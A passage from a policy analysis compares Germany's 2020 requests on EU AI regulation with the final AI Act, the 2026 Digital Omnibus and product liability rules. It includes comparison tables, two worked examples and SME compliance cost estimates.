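| More than two risk classes | Yes | Clear criteria, case by case if possible | Review of the two-class system | Not mentioned |
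| Register of high-risk AI | Suggested | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Duty to report incidents | Suggested | Not mentioned | A reporting duty to be considered | Not mentioned |
| Liability | Limited changes to EU product liability | Few changes, if any | Liability without fault for operators of high-risk AI | Not mentioned |

The letter is a short reply to a resolution that dealt largely with research funding, data and digital sovereignty, and only one of the letter's answers concerns the White Paper in any detail. Its omissions are therefore weak evidence that the economics ministry cared less about the register and the extra classes than other ministries did. The government also wrote that it could take up ideas from the Data Ethics Commission "where appropriate", and noted that it had commissioned a feasibility study on the supervision of algorithms. These statements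 commit the government to very little, but they are hardly a retreat from regulation.

### Altmaier's part in the response

As a cabinet member, Altmaier shared political responsibility for the government response, but the final text does not show what he argued for while ministries were preparing it. He may have supported the register and the additional risk classes, accepted them in exchange for the passages on SMEs, or opposed them and lost.

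The passages on small firms and room for innovation resemble Altmaier's earlier statements, but they are weak evidence of his influence. The European Commission had already made the argument about small firms in the White Paper, and the coalition groups made it in their motion. By 2020 it was common ground among people who disagreed about how strict the law should be.

Some passages also take different approaches, as one might expect if several ministries contributed. In the part on AI rules, the German Federal Government suggested that EU law could help users and consumers enforce their rights by changing the burden of proof in disputes. But in the part on liability, it resisted such changes and wanted to leave operator rules to national lawmakers. Early drafts or the ministries' comments on them could show who wanted which passage. The March 2021 letter came from Altmaier's own ministry,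 but it too sets out the whole government's position.

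## What the EU AI Act decided on the disputed points

Altmaier left office in December 2021, eight months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act and two years before the European Parliament and the member states agreed on its content. A new government of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals represented Germany in the final negotiations. The final law contains most of what the German government requested in 2020, including several of the stricter points, though sometimes in a weaker form.

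### The German requests in the final law

The Act dropped the two-part test. Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under an EU safety law listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment, or because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam scoring or credit scoring. Unless an Annex III system profiles individuals, its provider can still argue that it poses no significant risk, but must document that judgement and register the system.

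| German request of 2020 | AI Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More than two risk classes | Articles 5, 6 and 50 | Four levels, with only light duties between high and minimal risk |
| High risk without the two-part test | Article 6, Annexes I and III | Yes |
| Register of high-risk AI | Articles 49 and 71 | Yes for Annex III, no for AI in regulated products |
| Duty to report incidents | Article 73 | Yes, for serious incidents |
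| Exemption for research | Article 2(6) and 2(8) | Yes, but not for tests in real-world conditions |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Articles 57 and 58 | Every country needs access to at least one |
| Relief for SMEs | Articles 11, 62, 63 and 99 | Simpler paperwork, lower fees and lower maximum fines, but no exemption |

The first row is the weakest match. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. But the duties at the "limited" level are mostly about disclosure. For example, users must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act has no equivalent of the published risk assessment that the Data Ethics Commission wanted from level 2 upwards, so the hotel with its weekend prices has almost no duties. Chivot's fear that dating apps would face the same scrutiny as credit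 scoring did not come true either.

The Germans got more of what they wanted on two other points. Police and border authorities register their systems in a non-public part of the database, which partly provides the separate arrangement the government had wanted for security agencies. The Act also applies to providers anywhere in the world who sell in the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Both Kelber and the Bundesrat had asked for this worldwide scope.

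### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The main rules for high-risk AI should have applied from August 2026. Companies were supposed to meet them using harmonised standards, technical documents that give a firm that follows them a legal presumption of compliance. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one standard, on quality management.

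In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to delay and simplify parts of the law. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. As of December 2026, the timetable is as follows:

- **Already in force:** The first eight bans have applied since February 2025, the duties for general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and most of the remaining rules since August 2026.
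- **2 December 2026:** A ninth ban took effect, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Older systems that generate text, images, audio or video must now mark their output as artificial.
- **2 August 2027:** National regulatory sandboxes must be running, a year later than planned.
- **2 December 2027:** The high-risk rules begin to apply to the uses in Annex III, sixteen months late.
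- **2 August 2028:** They begin to apply to AI in the products covered by Annex I, a year late.

A company that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which now excludes AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance where no one's safety is at stake. The Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. Where other product laws already give the same protection, the Commission can stop the overlapping parts of the AI Act from applying.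 This is close to Germany's 2020 request to build on existing checks.

The Omnibus also allows all SMEs without partner or linked companies to set up a simplified quality management system, which only microenterprises could do before. It extends some of the relief for SMEs, including a short form for technical documentation and the lower ceiling on fines, to somewhat larger firms, the "small mid-caps". Companies that provide or use AI must still support their staff in learning about it, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

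In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that the EU had only given itself more time. That is largely true for makers of recruitment software, which face much the same requirements sixteen months later. It is less true for machine builders, which will be able to deal with one body of law instead of two. The level of protection is still supposed to stay the same for machinery, so the saving should come from less duplication, not lower requirements.

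### Liability

The outcome on liability was close to what the German government had wanted in 2020. The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, expressly includes software and AI systems, as the government had asked. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It also makes claims easier to prove, since courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume that a product was defective.

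The German government had seen no need for EU rules on the liability of operators, and there are none, so operator liability still differs from country to country. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims against people who had used or provided AI negligently. The proposal did not include liability without fault, which the coalition's parliamentary groups had demanded for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

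### Two examples

A ten-person firm that sells banks software for scoring consumer loan applicants would probably have faced no new duties under the White Paper's two-part test unless the EU had added banking to its list of risky sectors. The European Commission may have meant to cover such software anyway, because it used a rejected credit card application to illustrate human oversight, a requirement it planned only for high-risk AI.

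The Data Ethics Commission put credit scoring by companies with massive market power at level 4, where the companies might have had to disclose their scoring formula. The ten-person firm has no such power, so its system might have been placed at level 3, where an authority could still require approval before use.

The AI Act makes no such distinction. Annex III covers software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, whoever makes it, except software used to detect fraud. From December 2027 the firm will have to carry out a conformity assessment, which it can do itself, and register the product. The bank must assess the software's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and a rejected applicant can ask what role the software played in the decision. No one has to publish the formula. The Act is therefore milder than the Data Ethics Commission's plan for the dominant scoring company,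 but about as demanding for the small firm.

The second example is predictive maintenance. A factory installs software that reads vibration and temperature data from a metal press and estimates when a bearing will wear out. If the estimate is wrong, the factory replaces the bearing too early or the line stops for a day.

All three schemes treat predictive maintenance software leniently. Manufacturing was not among the White Paper's examples of risky sectors, and a stopped production line would hardly have met the second condition. The Data Ethics Commission would probably have put the software at level 1, alongside the drinks vending machine. Under the AI Act it falls outside the high-risk rules because it serves only to improve performance. The Omnibus does not name predictive maintenance, but the new exclusion fits it well.

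The results differ if the same software decides when to service the press's brake and workers reach under the press, because a worker could lose a hand if the software misses a fault. The Data Ethics Commission's scheme would assign the software a higher level because the potential harm is greater. The AI Act, as amended, treats any component whose failure endangers health as a safety component, even if it also serves another purpose. If machinery law also requires an outside assessment of the press, the software is high-risk, and its maker will have to meet the new requirements in the Machinery Regulation. Under the two-part test, the new AI rules would not have applied to the software if manufacturing was not on the list of sectors, although ordinary machine safety law still would have.

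### The cost for a small firm

The warning about SMEs depends on the cost of compliance. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the provider about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system worth 170,000 euros. Checking compliance would add 3,000 to 7,500 euros, bringing the total to 9,000 to 14,500 euros, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. Companies using such a system might spend a further 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year on human oversight.

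The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank for which Chivot had criticised the German position, gave a far higher figure a few months later. It calculated that, for an SME with a turnover of 10 million euros, a high-risk system could cost up to 400,000 euros and cut profit by 40 per cent.

The two figures differ mainly because the Commission's covers the work on one AI system, while the think tank's also includes the cost of a quality management system. This is the set of written procedures for design, testing, data and record-keeping that the Act requires of every provider of high-risk AI. A study prepared for the Commission had estimated that it would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up and about 71,000 euros a year to maintain. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels institute that had worked on the study, objected that the full amount applies only to companies without such a system. Many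 manufacturers already have one because their customers or other product laws require it.

For the small firm in the earlier example, with a turnover of 2 million euros and a profit of 100,000, the Commission's estimate amounts to 9 to 15 per cent of one year's profit, which would be a nuisance. The think tank's maximum amounts to four years of profit, which would keep the firm out of the market. Which cost the firm faces depends almost entirely on whether it needs to build a quality management system from nothing, as a software start-up probably would and a medical device maker probably wouldn't.

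Wider access to simplified quality management is perhaps the most useful part of the Omnibus for small developers, because it reduces the cost that drove the higher estimate. The size of the reduction will depend on guidelines that the European Commission has yet to write. Under the same regulation, the simplification must not lower the level of protection.

Real costs cannot settle the dispute yet, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The closest thing to evidence is the Omnibus, in which lawmakers admitted that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected" and blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. These causes support the case for legal certainty at least as much as that for lighter rules.

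German companies also face obstacles other than the law. In a 2025 Bitkom survey of firms with at least 20 employees, 36 per cent used AI. About half named legal uncertainty as an obstacle, and about as many named a lack of technical knowledge. The survey also covered large companies, and "legal uncertainty" includes data protection, so the answers do not isolate the effect of the AI Act. Most small firms buy AI instead of developing it, so the 400,000-euro estimate is largely irrelevant to them. The warning is persuasive for the small group of young companies building high-risk products, but much less so for the Mittelstand as a whole.

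### The argument in Germany since 2023

In 2020 the German government wanted a broad definition of AI and a finer classification. By November 2023 a different German government, together with France and Italy, opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The three governments wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions. The Act nevertheless contains binding duties for what it calls general-purpose AI models, with stricter ones for the most powerful, although codes of practice help companies to meet them.

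Chancellor Friedrich Merz, like Altmaier a Christian Democrat, called in April 2026 for industrial AI to be exempt from the Act. Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, put the emphasis on the other side in May. Negotiators in Brussels had expected to agree on the Omnibus in late April but could not settle a closely related question, how to treat the products in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The compromise on machinery gave Merz part of what he wanted. The treatment of lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices did not change, and AI in machines will still have to meet safety requirements under machinery law.

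Merz sounded more cautious at the Digital Summit in Berlin on 2 November 2026. According to the CDU's own summary, Kerl's *Merz* (2026), the central message of his speech was that human values must guide AI. Rhein-Zeitung's *Merz* (2026) reported that he saw no reason for haste at any price. But the speech also fits the older argument about competitiveness. dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf* (2026) reported that he called for more speed in Germany and Europe. *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), a critique by the digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, quotes him as saying that only leaders in the technology can be sovereign.

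The group welcomed the chancellor's language but complained that his government tends to push for deregulation in Brussels. Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, made the same criticism, citing the government's wish to loosen the GDPR so that companies can train language models on personal data. He argued that this would mainly benefit the dominant American and Chinese companies. He gave no figures, and a small German developer would save on legal advice too. But the largest companies hold the most personal data, so a minister who wanted to help small firms catch up, as Altmaier did, would have reason to hesitate over the change.
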